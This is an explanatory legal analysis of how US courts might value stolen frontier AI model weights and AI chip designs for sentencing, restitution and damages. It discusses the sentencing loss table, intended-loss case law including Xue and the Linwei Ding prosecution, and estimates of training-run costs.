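# How courts might value stolen AI model weights and AI chip designs

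## How US courts put a figure on a stolen trade secret

Under US law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Stealing one is a federal crime, and the owner can also sue. A court may need to put a dollar figure on the harm before it can set a prison term, order the thief to repay the victim, or award damages. Judges have long done this for customer lists, chemical processes and source code, but they have almost no experience valuing the weights of a frontier AI model (the numbers that one of the most capable models has learned in training) or the design of an AI accelerator (a chip built to train or run such models). No US court appears to have valued stolen frontier weights yet.

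The closest case is the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential AI material from Google's network to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by replicating and modifying Google's technology. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out part of that verdict in August. The judge overturned the espionage counts but let the theft conviction stand, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft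 Trial*, and called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding is appealing, and no loss figure from the case seems to be public. Because the material concerned Google's chips and data-center systems, a figure would bear more directly on chip designs than on weights.

### What the law protects and what it punishes

The federal definition of a trade secret, in 18 U.S.C. §1839(3), covers all forms of scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, however stored, and its examples include designs, programs and codes. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states, where most of the leading US AI companies have their headquarters. Its jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, reduces the definition to three tests. The information must actually be secret, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep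 it secret, and it must have actual or potential economic value because it is secret.

Closely held weights pass these tests fairly easily, at least in theory. Copyright law requires a human author, which is a problem for numbers produced by a training process, but trade secret law does not. Selling access to a model over the internet does not disclose the weights, since customers see only outputs. Customers can train another model on those outputs, a practice called distillation, but that gives them an imitation and leaves the original file secret. A developer that publishes its weights for download gives up their secrecy. Chip designs are an older and easier case, but anyone who buys a chip may lawfully take it apart. Trade secret law therefore gives little protection to whatever an engineer can readily learn that way, though the design files remain secret.

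Congress made trade secret theft a federal crime in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which contains two offenses. Economic espionage, under §1831, requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent. The acts covered by *18 U.S.C. § 1831. Economic espionage* include taking a secret, copying, downloading or transmitting it without authorization, and receiving or buying it knowing it was stolen. Ordinary theft of trade secrets, under §1832, requires that the thief intend to benefit someone other than the owner and know that the theft will injure the owner. The Congressional Research Service gives the maximum prison terms as 15 years for espionage and 10 years for theft. These limits apply to each count, and prosecutors often charge several.

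Neither offense requires that the secret be worth any particular sum, but its value can affect the maximum fine. Under the U.S. Code's *Sec. 1831* (2021), an individual faces up to $5 million, while an organization faces up to the greater of $10 million or three times the secret's value to it. That value expressly includes the research and design expenses that the organization avoided by stealing. In 2016, Congress added a similar maximum to §1832, the greater of $5 million or three times the secret's value. The Supreme Court held in *Southern Union v. United States* (2012) that juries must find the facts that raise a maximum fine, so a prosecutor who wanted to use the multiplier would probably have to prove the value to a jury beyond reasonable doubt, a much heavier burden than the one at sentencing.

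### What is in the files

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the multipliers. Training adjusts them gradually to improve the outputs, and the developer saves them as large arrays of numbers. DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developer published its weights in December 2024, has 671 billion of them. At about one byte each, they take up roughly 700 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. To use a stolen copy, the holder needs a description of the network's structure, the tokenizer (the table that converts text to numbers and back), software to run the model, and one or more servers whose accelerators have enough memory to hold it. A skilled team can infer much of the structure from the shapes of the arrays, though an unusual design would slow the team down. The weights files do not include the training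 data, the training code or records of failed experiments, so a thief can run the model and train it further but would learn rather little about how to build its successor.

A chip design exists at several levels of detail. Specifications and architecture documents, in prose and diagrams, are the most general. Engineers then write the chip's logic in a hardware description language such as Verilog. Software tools turn that code into a network of logic gates, which is then developed into a layout, the exact geometry of every layer. The finished layout is sent to the factory at a stage called tape-out. A thief with the layout still needs a factory, and in practice one running the manufacturing process the layout was drawn for, because moving to another process means redoing much of the physical design. Modern accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging to join it to the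 processor, and compilers and other software needed to program the chip. A thief with only the architecture documents still has most of the engineering to do. "A stolen chip design" can therefore mean files from any of these stages, and the first step in valuing one is to find out which files were taken.

### Sentencing, restitution and damages

A court may have to value the same theft on three occasions, and the rules differ enough that the figures need not agree.

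At sentencing, the figure is called the loss. It raises the recommended prison term, but no one has to pay it. The loss can include harm that the thief intended but did not cause.

Restitution is money that the judge in the criminal case orders the thief to pay the victim. Under the Mandatory Victims Restitution Act of 1996, it covers only what the victim actually lost, not harm the thief intended but didn't cause. The Act does let victims recover some expenses of taking part in the investigation and prosecution, which the loss figure excludes. In *Lagos v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited that provision to government investigations and criminal proceedings, so a company cannot use it to recover what it spent on its own private investigation. The Act also allows a judge to refuse restitution for a property crime if working out the amount would burden the sentencing too much.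 That exception could easily apply to stolen weights. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Primer Loss*, an older guide to the case law, says that loss and restitution are separate issues and that no authority requires "symmetry" between them.

The owner of a stolen trade secret can sue for civil damages. Such suits were mainly a matter of state law when the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Trade Secrets* appeared, but the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 later added a federal claim. Under the Act, the owner can recover its actual loss, plus any unjust enrichment of the thief not already counted in that loss. A court may instead award a reasonable royalty, which is what a willing licensee would have paid. If the theft was willful and malicious, the court can add up to twice the damages to the award. Courts therefore ordinarily count the thief's gain in a civil award, whereas at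 sentencing they use it only as a fallback.

Most of what follows concerns sentencing, because its rules are the most detailed and list the candidate measures by name.

### The sentencing guideline, step by step

Federal judges begin sentencing with the guidelines manual written by the U.S. Sentencing Commission. They use it to turn the facts of a crime into an offense level, and a table combines that level with the defendant's criminal history to give a recommended range in months. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, but judges must still calculate the range correctly before they decide whether to follow it.

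Theft of trade secrets falls under guideline §2B1.1, which also governs fraud and most other theft. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025), the base offense level is 7 if the crime carries a maximum of 20 years or more, and 6 otherwise. Both trade secret offenses have lower maximums, so the level starts at 6. (A wire fraud conviction in the same case would make it 7.) The judge then adds up to 30 levels for the loss. The judge also adds 2 levels if the defendant knew or intended that the secret would leave the United States, or 4 if the defendant knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In the second case, the total cannot be lower than 14. An employee who exploited a position of trust can expect 2 more levels under a separate rule. No other adjustment comes close to 30 levels, so the loss amount often has the largest effect on the recommended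 range, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff observes in *Inflation as Good News*.

Loss is the greater of actual loss and intended loss. Both count only pecuniary harm, which is harm that is monetary or readily measurable in money, so damage to reputation is excluded. Actual loss is the reasonably foreseeable pecuniary harm that resulted from the offense, including harm that the defendant should have known was a potential result. Intended loss is the pecuniary harm that the defendant purposely sought to inflict, even if it was impossible or unlikely to occur. Proving that purpose is often the hard part of a trade secret case. If there is a loss but the court cannot reasonably determine it, the court uses the defendant's gain instead. The court may not use gain if it finds no loss.

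These definitions used to be in the commentary, the explanatory notes printed after each guideline. In 2022, the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held in *United States v. Banks* that the word "loss" in the guideline unambiguously meant actual loss, and that the commentary could not expand it to include intended loss. Other circuits kept applying the commentary, so the same crime could produce different sentencing ranges in different states. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 827*, in force since November 1, 2024, ended the split by moving the definitions into notes to the loss table, which are part of the guideline itself. The Commission estimated that before *Banks*, courts in the Third Circuit had used intended loss in sentencing about 50 people a year.

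The government must prove the loss by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the figure is more likely right than not. The Ninth Circuit used to require clear and convincing evidence when a finding would greatly lengthen the sentence. It dropped that rule in *United States v. Lucas* (2024), so a federal judge in California can now add 30 offense levels under the preponderance standard.

Nor does the figure have to be exact. Under Application Note 3(B), the judge "need only make a reasonable estimate of the loss" from the available information, and appeals courts give that estimate deference. The U.S. Sentencing Commission lists factors for judges to consider "as appropriate and practicable under the circumstances":

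- the fair market value of the property taken, copied or destroyed, or the victim's cost of replacing it if market value is impracticable to determine or inadequately measures the harm
- for proprietary information such as trade secrets, the cost of developing it or the reduction in its value that resulted from the offense
- the cost of repairing damaged property
- the approximate number of victims multiplied by the average loss to each
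- the fall in the value of shares or other corporate assets that resulted from the offense
- more general factors, such as the scope and duration of the offense and the revenues of similar operations

Two words in this list matter a good deal for AI. Because the first factor includes the word "copied", a judge can consider market value even when the owner still has the original. The word "or" makes development cost and reduction in value alternatives, and the note does not rank them. For a stolen file that nobody has yet used, the development cost could be hundreds of millions of dollars while the reduction in value is close to nothing.

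Unlike the definitions, the factors and the reasonable-estimate rule stayed in the commentary in 2024. The guideline's text defines actual loss as harm "that resulted from the offense". Money that a developer spent on training before the theft, and would have spent anyway, did not result from the theft. A defendant could therefore argue that commentary listing development cost as a measure of loss goes beyond the text, just as the old note on intended loss did in *Banks*. There is some precedent for this argument in *United States v. Riccardi* (2021), where the Sixth Circuit refused to apply another part of the same commentary, which set a minimum loss of $500 for each stolen gift card. The Ninth Circuit has also adopted the stricter test for deferring to commentary. Prosecutors could reasonably reply that the note describes evidence for estimating harm and does not redefine it. With sums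 this large, a defense lawyer would certainly make the argument, but no one can predict whether it would succeed for AI weights.

The loss figure also excludes interest, penalties and the victim's costs of helping the prosecution. Courts subtract the value of anything the thief returned before the victim or the authorities detected the crime, though this credit makes little sense for a file that anyone can copy. If the thief also violated the federal computer crime statute, as an outside hacker normally would, actual loss includes the victim's reasonable costs of responding, assessing the damage and restoring its systems, even if those costs were unforeseeable. An outside hacker can therefore face a larger loss figure than an employee who takes the same file.

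The manual also listed grounds for departing from the calculated range until the Commission eliminated departures in November 2025. A judge who thinks the loss figure badly misstates the seriousness of the crime now has to vary from the range under the general sentencing statute, 18 U.S.C. §3553(a).

### The loss table since November 2026

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised every amount in the table, effective November 1, 2026, the first change since 2015. A loss of $9,000 or less now adds nothing; the old limit was $6,500. Above that, the steps are as follows.

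| Levels added | Loss of more than (before November 2026) | Loss of more than (now) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6,500 | $9,000 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| 6 | $40,000 | $55,000 |
| 8 | $95,000 | $150,000 |
| 10 | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| 12 | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| 14 | $550,000 | $750,000 |
| 16 | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| 18 | $3.5 million | $5 million |
| 20 | $9.5 million | $15 million |
| 22 | $25 million | $35 million |
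| 24 | $65 million | $90 million |
| 26 | $150 million | $200 million |
| 28 | $250 million | $350 million |
| 30 | $550 million | $750 million |

The Commission changed the amounts only to adjust for inflation. It multiplied each one by 1.36, to match the rise in consumer prices since 2014, and rounded the result. Rounding moved some steps much further than others. The $9.5 million step rose 58 percent to $15 million, while the $150 million step rose 33 percent to $200 million. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) had also included a proposal to restructure the table, but the amended version keeps all the old steps. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Data Briefing Video Transcript* (2026), staff estimated that the adjustment would take two levels off for 37 percent of the people sentenced under §2B1.1. A $600 million loss, for example, adds 28 levels instead of 30. Courts normally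 apply the manual in force at sentencing, so the new amounts also help defendants whose thefts came before the change.

Courts rarely use the upper rows. They sentenced 4,767 people under this guideline in fiscal year 2025, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Number of Sentenced Individuals in Each §2B1.1 Loss Table Category* puts only six of them in the top row, which then began at $550 million. The median case fell between $150,000 and $250,000. If a court measured a theft of frontier weights by development cost, the loss could fall in a part of the table that judges have hardly any experience with.

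Precision also soon stops mattering in this part of the table. Every loss above $750 million adds the same 30 levels, and the statutory maximum often limits the sentence before the loss gets that high. Suppose a defendant with no criminal record is convicted at trial on a single count under §1832. A base level of 6 plus 26 for a loss above $200 million makes 32, for which the recommended range is 121 to 151 months, but the maximum for the count is 120. If the same defendant was an employee who abused a position of trust and meant to send the files abroad, those facts add 4 levels, and the range reaches 121 to 151 months once the loss passes $35 million. Once the range is above the maximum, a larger loss lengthens the recommended sentence only if there are more counts, whose terms the judge can stack. Valuation disputes at sentencing are therefore mostly about whether the loss is near zero,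 in the low millions, or in the tens of millions and up. Restitution and civil damages have no such ceiling, so the exact figure matters there.

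## Proving that the thief meant to cause the loss

A secret worth billions of dollars can produce a loss of zero at sentencing. The owner of a copied file still has it, and if investigators catch the thief before the copy reaches anyone else, the theft probably hasn't affected the owner's sales, so there is no actual loss. There may be no intended loss either, because many thieves are trying to get a better job or a head start on their own company rather than to cost the owner money. If there is no loss of either kind, the judge can't use the thief's gain instead.

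Three federal appeals courts have dealt with large intended-loss figures for stolen trade secrets, and none of the figures survived.

### Trading algorithms, cancer research and can coatings

Yihao Pu worked at two high-frequency trading firms and took files from their trading algorithms. He traded with them on his own account and lost about $40,000. After he pleaded guilty, the district judge treated the firms' cost of developing the algorithms, roughly $12 million, as the loss Pu had intended, and sentenced him to three years in prison. In *United States v. Pu* (2016), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the sentence because nothing in the record showed that Pu intended a loss of that size. The court held that judges may consider development cost when they estimate a loss, but prosecutors must still show that the thief more likely than not intended to cause that much loss.

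Pu's judge applied an older and looser definition of intended loss, harm "intended to result from the offense". In November 2015, the Sentencing Commission changed this to harm the defendant "purposely sought to inflict", so a thief sentenced today has a somewhat better argument than Pu had.

The two sides' loss figures were furthest apart in the case of Yu Xue, a scientist at a Pennsylvania research site of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). While working there, she set up a company in China called Renopharma with Tao Li and others, and sent them about 200 GSK documents, some containing trade secrets. The documents covered an antibody meant to treat certain cancers, three "platforms" (GSK's standard procedures for developing antibodies and other products) and about a dozen products still in development. Xue and Li each pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to steal trade secrets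 and left the loss for the judge to decide.

The judge heard three days of evidence on the intended loss. The government's economist put it above $1 billion, and the defense put it at $0. The government's figure would have made the recommended range life in prison for both defendants, but prosecutors asked for the most that the plea agreements allowed, which was ten years for Xue and seven for Li. The judge found that neither defendant had set out to cost GSK money and that the intended loss was therefore $0. He also found, in the alternative, that the defense had rebutted the government's valuation. Xue's recommended range came to 12 to 18 months, and she received 8 months. Li was sentenced to the 59 days he had already served.

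The government appealed and lost. Chief Judge Chagares's opinion in *United States of America v. Yu Xue* (2022) is the fullest treatment of the question by any appeals court. Everyone agreed that GSK's actual loss was $0. The government argued that the sentencing judge still had to put a value on the secrets, using either their development cost or what the defendants hoped to gain. Chagares answered that this assumed what prosecutors needed to prove, that Xue and Li meant to inflict a loss of that amount. Development cost and market value can be used to measure an intended loss, but they aren't evidence that anyone intended one.

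The Third Circuit had worked out its approach a year earlier in *United States v. Kirschner* (2021), a case about counterfeit coins. Most of the loss came from the market value of six types of rare coin, which the trial judge had discounted based on the defendant's past sales of more common counterfeits. But the judge never found that the defendant meant to sell the rare ones at those discounted prices, and prosecutors hadn't shown that he knew what they were worth. The Third Circuit said a judge must do a "deeper analysis" and find that the defendant purposely sought each component of the loss. The judge doesn't need direct proof of the defendant's state of mind and can draw reasonable inferences from what he did.

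The government had several further arguments in Xue's case, and all of them would come up again in a prosecution over model weights.

One argument was that theft harms the owner of a trade secret by its nature. It ends the owner's exclusive control, makes its investment worth less by comparison, and shows publicly that it can't keep its secrets. Chagares held that losing exclusive control, or suffering bad publicity about security, is not pecuniary harm "without more". That qualification leaves prosecutors some room. If a licensee canceled a contract because the technology was no longer exclusive, the owner would have lost money, and a thief who wanted that would have intended a loss. But prosecutors must prove the financial loss, and a mere risk of lost profits or a lower share price isn't enough to show that the thief intended either.

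The government also argued that a thief who means to profit from a secret must mean to harm its owner. The trial judge had found that Xue and Li did not use GSK's secrets to raise investment or to develop competing products, and he dismissed the financial statements they showed to investors as puffery. The Third Circuit accepted those findings. But Chagares added in a footnote that the court disagreed with the trial judge to the extent he had suggested that a thief's intended gain can never support an inference of intended loss. Prosecutors in an AI case would certainly cite that footnote.

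Finally, the court said that the guilty pleas didn't prove an intended loss. Xue and Li had admitted meaning or knowing that they would injure GSK, but the injury in the statute needn't be financial, and knowing that harm will follow is different from seeking it. A conviction therefore doesn't establish that the thief intended any financial loss.

The Sixth Circuit's decision in *United States v. You* (2023) is narrower. Xiaorong You, a chemist, stole formulas for the coatings inside drink cans, which prosecutors said had cost nearly $120 million to develop. A jury convicted her and the judge sentenced her to 14 years in prison. The Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions but vacated the sentence because of how the judge had calculated intended loss. Xiaorong You had a Chinese manufacturer as a partner and a plan to produce the coatings, which is much more than Renopharma had. The decision therefore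 suggests that even when a thief has a real plan to compete, the judge must still connect that plan to a dollar figure.

None of these decisions binds the federal courts in California. But the wording they depended on is now in the guideline's own text, and a defense lawyer in California would start with *Xue*.

### The Google case

Linwei Ding's lawyers made much the same argument in San Francisco in August 2026, in the prosecution that most closely resembles a case about stolen AI chip designs.

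Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on its supercomputing data centers. In spring 2022, he began copying text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal cloud account, as reported in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. A Google security manager testified that pasting the text removed information that would have identified Google as the author, according to the case summaries in Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The government counted 1,255 documents, which it estimated at 14,000 pages. Other accounts give a figure of about 2,000 pages, which probably covers only the material that prosecutors said contained trade secrets.

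The files described Google's TPUs, the GPU systems it uses, the links between chips, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). They also covered a custom network card called SmartNIC. Reuters reported that some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. None of the coverage mentions model weights.

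While still at Google, Ding became involved with a Chinese technology company, Rongshu, which offered to make him its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models. He also applied that year to a talent program sponsored by the Chinese government. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December, shortly before he left Google.

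Prosecutors had to prove that the secrets had value, so the subject came up repeatedly at the trial in January 2026. They told the jury that the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. They also said the documents undercut a decade of Google's work and millions of dollars of investment. A defense expert testified that nobody could use the documents to replicate Google's technology and that they had minimal value to competitors. Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo said in closing that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secrets to anybody.

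On January 29 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of trade secrets. The verdict means the jurors thought each category had some value, but they didn't have to decide how much.

Judge Vince Chhabria then spent several months considering whether the evidence supported the verdict. On June 29 he upheld the theft counts, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On August 20 he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. Ding had finished uploading the files in April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from that autumn, and Chhabria did not think a jury could infer from it what Ding had intended when he took the files. He wrote that the evidence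 merely suggested that by the end of 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

Both rulings helped the defense at sentencing. Intending to benefit oneself is enough for a theft conviction, but under the reasoning in *Xue* it is not the same as intending to cost Google money. Intending to make money from the Chinese government arguably has even less to do with causing Google a loss. Google doesn't run cloud data centers in mainland China, so a supercomputer that Zhisuan built there would not obviously have taken a customer from Google.

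The acquittal also removed the most obvious basis for the 4-level foreign-government increase, because since November 2024 the guidelines have generally barred judges from counting conduct for which the defendant was acquitted in federal court. The increase carries a minimum offense level, which would have meant a range of at least 15 to 21 months for someone with no criminal record.

Ding asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), his memorandum argued that the proper range was zero to six months because Google suffered no actual loss and prosecutors could not show that he intended any financial harm. That range corresponds to an offense level of 8 or lower, so it is possible only if the court adds nothing for loss. His lawyers also relied on the judge's finding that Ding never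 used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his startup going.

An intended loss counts even if the plan could never have worked, which weakens this last point. A businessman who sincerely plans to take a rival's customers intends a loss, however small his chances. His incompetence matters as evidence of what he expected, and the judge in *Xue* treated the inflated financial statements that way. Prosecutors evidently argued for an intended loss, since the defense attacked their "intended-loss theory", but the published coverage gives neither their dollar figure nor the judge's finding on loss.

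On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today reports $25,000, and the press coverage doesn't resolve the difference.

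It is hard to infer from Ding's sentence what loss the judge found. With no loss, the base level of 6 plus 2 for sending secrets abroad and 2 for abusing a position of trust makes 10, and the range at that level is 6 to 12 months. Ding's sentence falls within that range. But the judge could just as well have found a loss of several million dollars, thought the resulting range absurd for a theft he had called "feeble", and gone far below it. He may also have stopped a day short of a year for a reason unrelated to loss. Under immigration law, a theft sentence of a year or more counts as an aggravated felony, which makes deportation close to certain for a noncitizen such as Ding.

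Ding's lawyers had said that Google lost nothing, and the restitution order does not necessarily mean that the judge disagreed. Restitution, unlike the loss figure, can include Google's costs of helping the prosecution, and something under $190,000 is a plausible total for several years of that help.

Ding was appealing in October, when the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can also appeal when a judge enters an acquittal after a guilty verdict, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. They had 30 days to do so, and no such appeal has been reported.

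### The figure in the Levandowski plea

An earlier theft from Google did produce a public loss figure. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer in Google's self-driving car program, downloaded thousands of the program's files in 2016 as he prepared to leave the company. He pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts of trade secret theft, for taking one internal document that tracked the program's weekly progress at the end of 2015, and admitted that he took it to benefit himself and Uber. He also agreed that a reasonable estimate of the loss was "up to $1,500,000", according to the Justice Department's press release *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*.

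The lawyers seem to have taken the number from the loss table. Under the table then in force, $1.5 million was the top of the row that added 14 levels. With a base of 6 and the usual 3 off for a guilty plea, the offense level comes to 17, which gives a range of 24 to 30 months. In the *United States’ Sentencing Memo* (2020), prosecutors asked for 27 months and called it the middle of the range. So the two sides probably agreed on a row and wrote it down as "up to $1,500,000".

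Judge William Alsup sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and $756,499.22 in restitution. Levandowski served none of the prison term because President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Alsup called the theft "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", which is hard to reconcile with a loss that would be modest for a mid-sized embezzlement. Two years earlier, Uber had settled a civil suit over Google's self-driving technology for shares worth about $245 million. The plea figure is an example of what prosecutors will accept to avoid a fight over valuation, but it is a poor benchmark for the value of AI engineering files.

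### What would show intent in a theft of weights

No court has applied the intent requirement to model weights, so this analysis relies on analogy. Prosecutors would have to prove both that the thief wanted the developer to lose money and roughly how much, and strong evidence of one may not help prove the other.

The best evidence is probably a plan to sell to the developer's own customers. Suppose a thief rents servers, loads the stolen weights and writes to the developer's largest customers offering the same model at half the price. This shows that the thief meant to cause the loss, because every sale the thief hopes to make is one the developer would otherwise have made. The plan can also be used to calculate the amount. If those customers bring the developer $20 million a year in profit and the thief meant to take half of them for a year, the intended loss is around $10 million, which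 adds 18 levels under the current table. The model may have cost fifty times that to train, but *Pu* and *Xue* offer no obvious basis for using such a plan to count the training cost as intended loss.

A slide deck that promises investors a billion dollars in revenue could be puffery, as the judge found in *Xue*. Server contracts, a price list and replies from customers are much stronger evidence of intent.

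A thief's asking price is only partial evidence of intended loss. If a thief offers the weights for $50 million, the price shows what the thief hoped to gain, and the footnote in *Xue* lets a judge consider it. Whether the developer would have lost anything depends on the buyer. If the buyer is a company that would otherwise have paid the developer for a license, the developer loses a sale, and the asking price is a fair first estimate of the loss. If the buyer is a foreign intelligence service, the developer loses no revenue because it would never have sold to that buyer, though the guideline's increases for foreign involvement would still apply. An offer to anyone who will pay falls somewhere in between, and a careful judge would want to know who was likely to bid.

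A buyer's instructions can show a purpose that the theft alone doesn't. A message in which a rival lab says it needs the weights to undercut the developer's next release would be powerful evidence against the rival. It would also count against a thief who read it and went along, but the test under the guideline is what harm the defendant sought, and an engineer who only wanted the fee could argue that they didn't care what the rival planned to do. I expect most judges would have little patience with that argument, but it isn't frivolous.

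Intent is easier to prove when the thief demands a ransom. Someone who threatens to publish the weights unless the developer pays $30 million is trying to take $30 million from the developer, so the court doesn't have to infer intent. Prosecutors would probably also charge extortion, which has its own guideline.

It is less clear that a thief who publishes secrets without making a demand meant to cause the loss. At oral argument in *Xue*, the defense lawyers themselves said that posting secrets online for others to copy might support an inference of intended harm, as might using them to compete directly against the owner. But a leaker who thinks that powerful models should belong to everyone might publish knowing that the developer will lose money, but not for that purpose. Prosecutors would then do better to rely on actual loss, which doesn't depend on the leaker's purpose.

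Other facts that would be prominent at trial are weak evidence that the thief intended a loss. A thief may know exactly what the model cost to train, and in *Kirschner* the defendant's ignorance of the coins' value counted against the government. But a thief can know the cost without wanting the developer to lose that amount. Hiding the copying shows only that the thief knew it was wrong or feared being fired. Plans to study the weights, run them privately or use them to get a better job suggest that the thief wanted to benefit, and the developer may never lose a customer as a result.

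A thief could compete using stolen weights much sooner than using GSK's research or Google's chip documents, which helps prosecutors. Renopharma would have needed years of laboratory work and clinical trials before it could sell a drug, and Zhisuan was a long way from having a supercomputer, so it was easy to doubt that either would ever take business from anyone. A competent team with stolen weights and enough servers could be selling access within days. When a thief takes weights to a company that already sells a competing model, it is fairly natural to infer that both meant to win customers from the developer. A thief with a chip design still has to pay for engineering, manufacturing and software, so the case is much more like Xue's or Ding's.

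### The objection that most thefts come to zero

In *Xue*, the government warned that if the loss was zero on those facts, the increase for intended loss would never apply to stolen trade secrets. Chagares replied that the government was disagreeing with the trial judge about what to infer from the record. The government believed that Xue and Li meant to develop drugs from GSK's information or raise money with it. The trial judge did not, and his finding was not clearly wrong. Under the same rule, a court with better evidence of intent could find a large loss.

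That is right as a matter of law, and "never" was an exaggeration. But the government had a point about what happens in practice. Thieves who are caught early haven't yet approached a customer, named a price or launched anything, so the record contains little except the copying. A company with good security tends to catch them at that stage, and the better its security, the closer the loss gets to zero. This seems perverse for frontier weights, since the aim is to stop the copy before anyone uses it.

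A reasonable answer is that the loss table measures money, and someone who neither took any nor tried to shouldn't get the same increase as a fraudster who cost his victims a billion dollars. The Commission chose the word "purposely" deliberately. A judge who thinks stealing weights is serious for other reasons can say so and go above the range, up to ten years on each theft count. But the judge doesn't have to, and the judge in *Xue* went below the range, which began at 12 months, and imposed 8.

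## What model weights cost to develop

Once prosecutors have the evidence of intent that was missing in *Pu* and *Xue*, they can measure the loss by "the cost of developing that information", a phrase from the guideline's note on trade secrets. For a drug or a can coating, that cost is mostly salaries and years of laboratory work. For model weights, the biggest cost is usually computer time, which developers log in detail.

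### Pricing the final training run

The narrowest measure covers only the final training run, the single computation that produces the released model. The formula is short:

cost of the run = number of chips × hours × cost per chip-hour

The research group Epoch AI estimated the cost of training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the rental price per chip-hour. It estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of each range give about 185 million chip-hours and a cost of roughly $390 million. The low values give $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion. Under the current loss table, $130 million adds 24 offense levels, $390 million adds 28 and $1.2 billion adds 30. Epoch AI relied partly on satellite images of a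 Microsoft data center in Arizona. A court would have the developer's own logs, which should establish the number of chips and the hours but not the price per chip-hour.

Outsiders who don't know the size of the cluster can estimate the chip-hours from the number of arithmetic operations in the run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) divides the number of operations by what one chip could do in an hour at full speed, then corrects for the fraction of that speed that chips reach in practice, which it assumes is 15 to 35 percent for most training. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's GPT-4o, would need about 22 million chip-hours on chips that can do 989 trillion operations a second and run at 25 percent of full speed. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $45 million. The cost would be $75 million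 at 15 percent of full speed and $32 million at 35 percent.

There are at least three ways to calculate the computing cost of a training run. The first uses the cloud rental price, which is what a customer would pay a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft for the same chips by the hour. The second uses the amortized cost, which spreads the purchase price of the hardware over its working life, assigns the training run its share, and adds the cost of electricity. The third uses the full purchase price of the cluster, regardless of how many hours the run took.

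*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used the amortized method for its main estimates and the others for comparison. It found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. The methods can give widely different estimates, as they do for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. The rental figure here comes from Stanford's 2024 *AI Index*, which used Epoch AI's data, and the other two come from Cottier and colleagues.

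| Method | Estimate for GPT-4 | Levels added under the current table |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware plus energy | $40 million | 22 |
| Cloud rental price | $78 million | 22 |
| Full purchase price of the cluster | $800 million | 30 |

The cluster's $800 million purchase price is the hardest figure to defend, because OpenAI and Microsoft still had the cluster when the run ended and could train the next model on it. A prosecutor who used that figure would be counting hardware that nobody stole. The price measures the capital someone needs to start training, rather than the cost of developing the weights.

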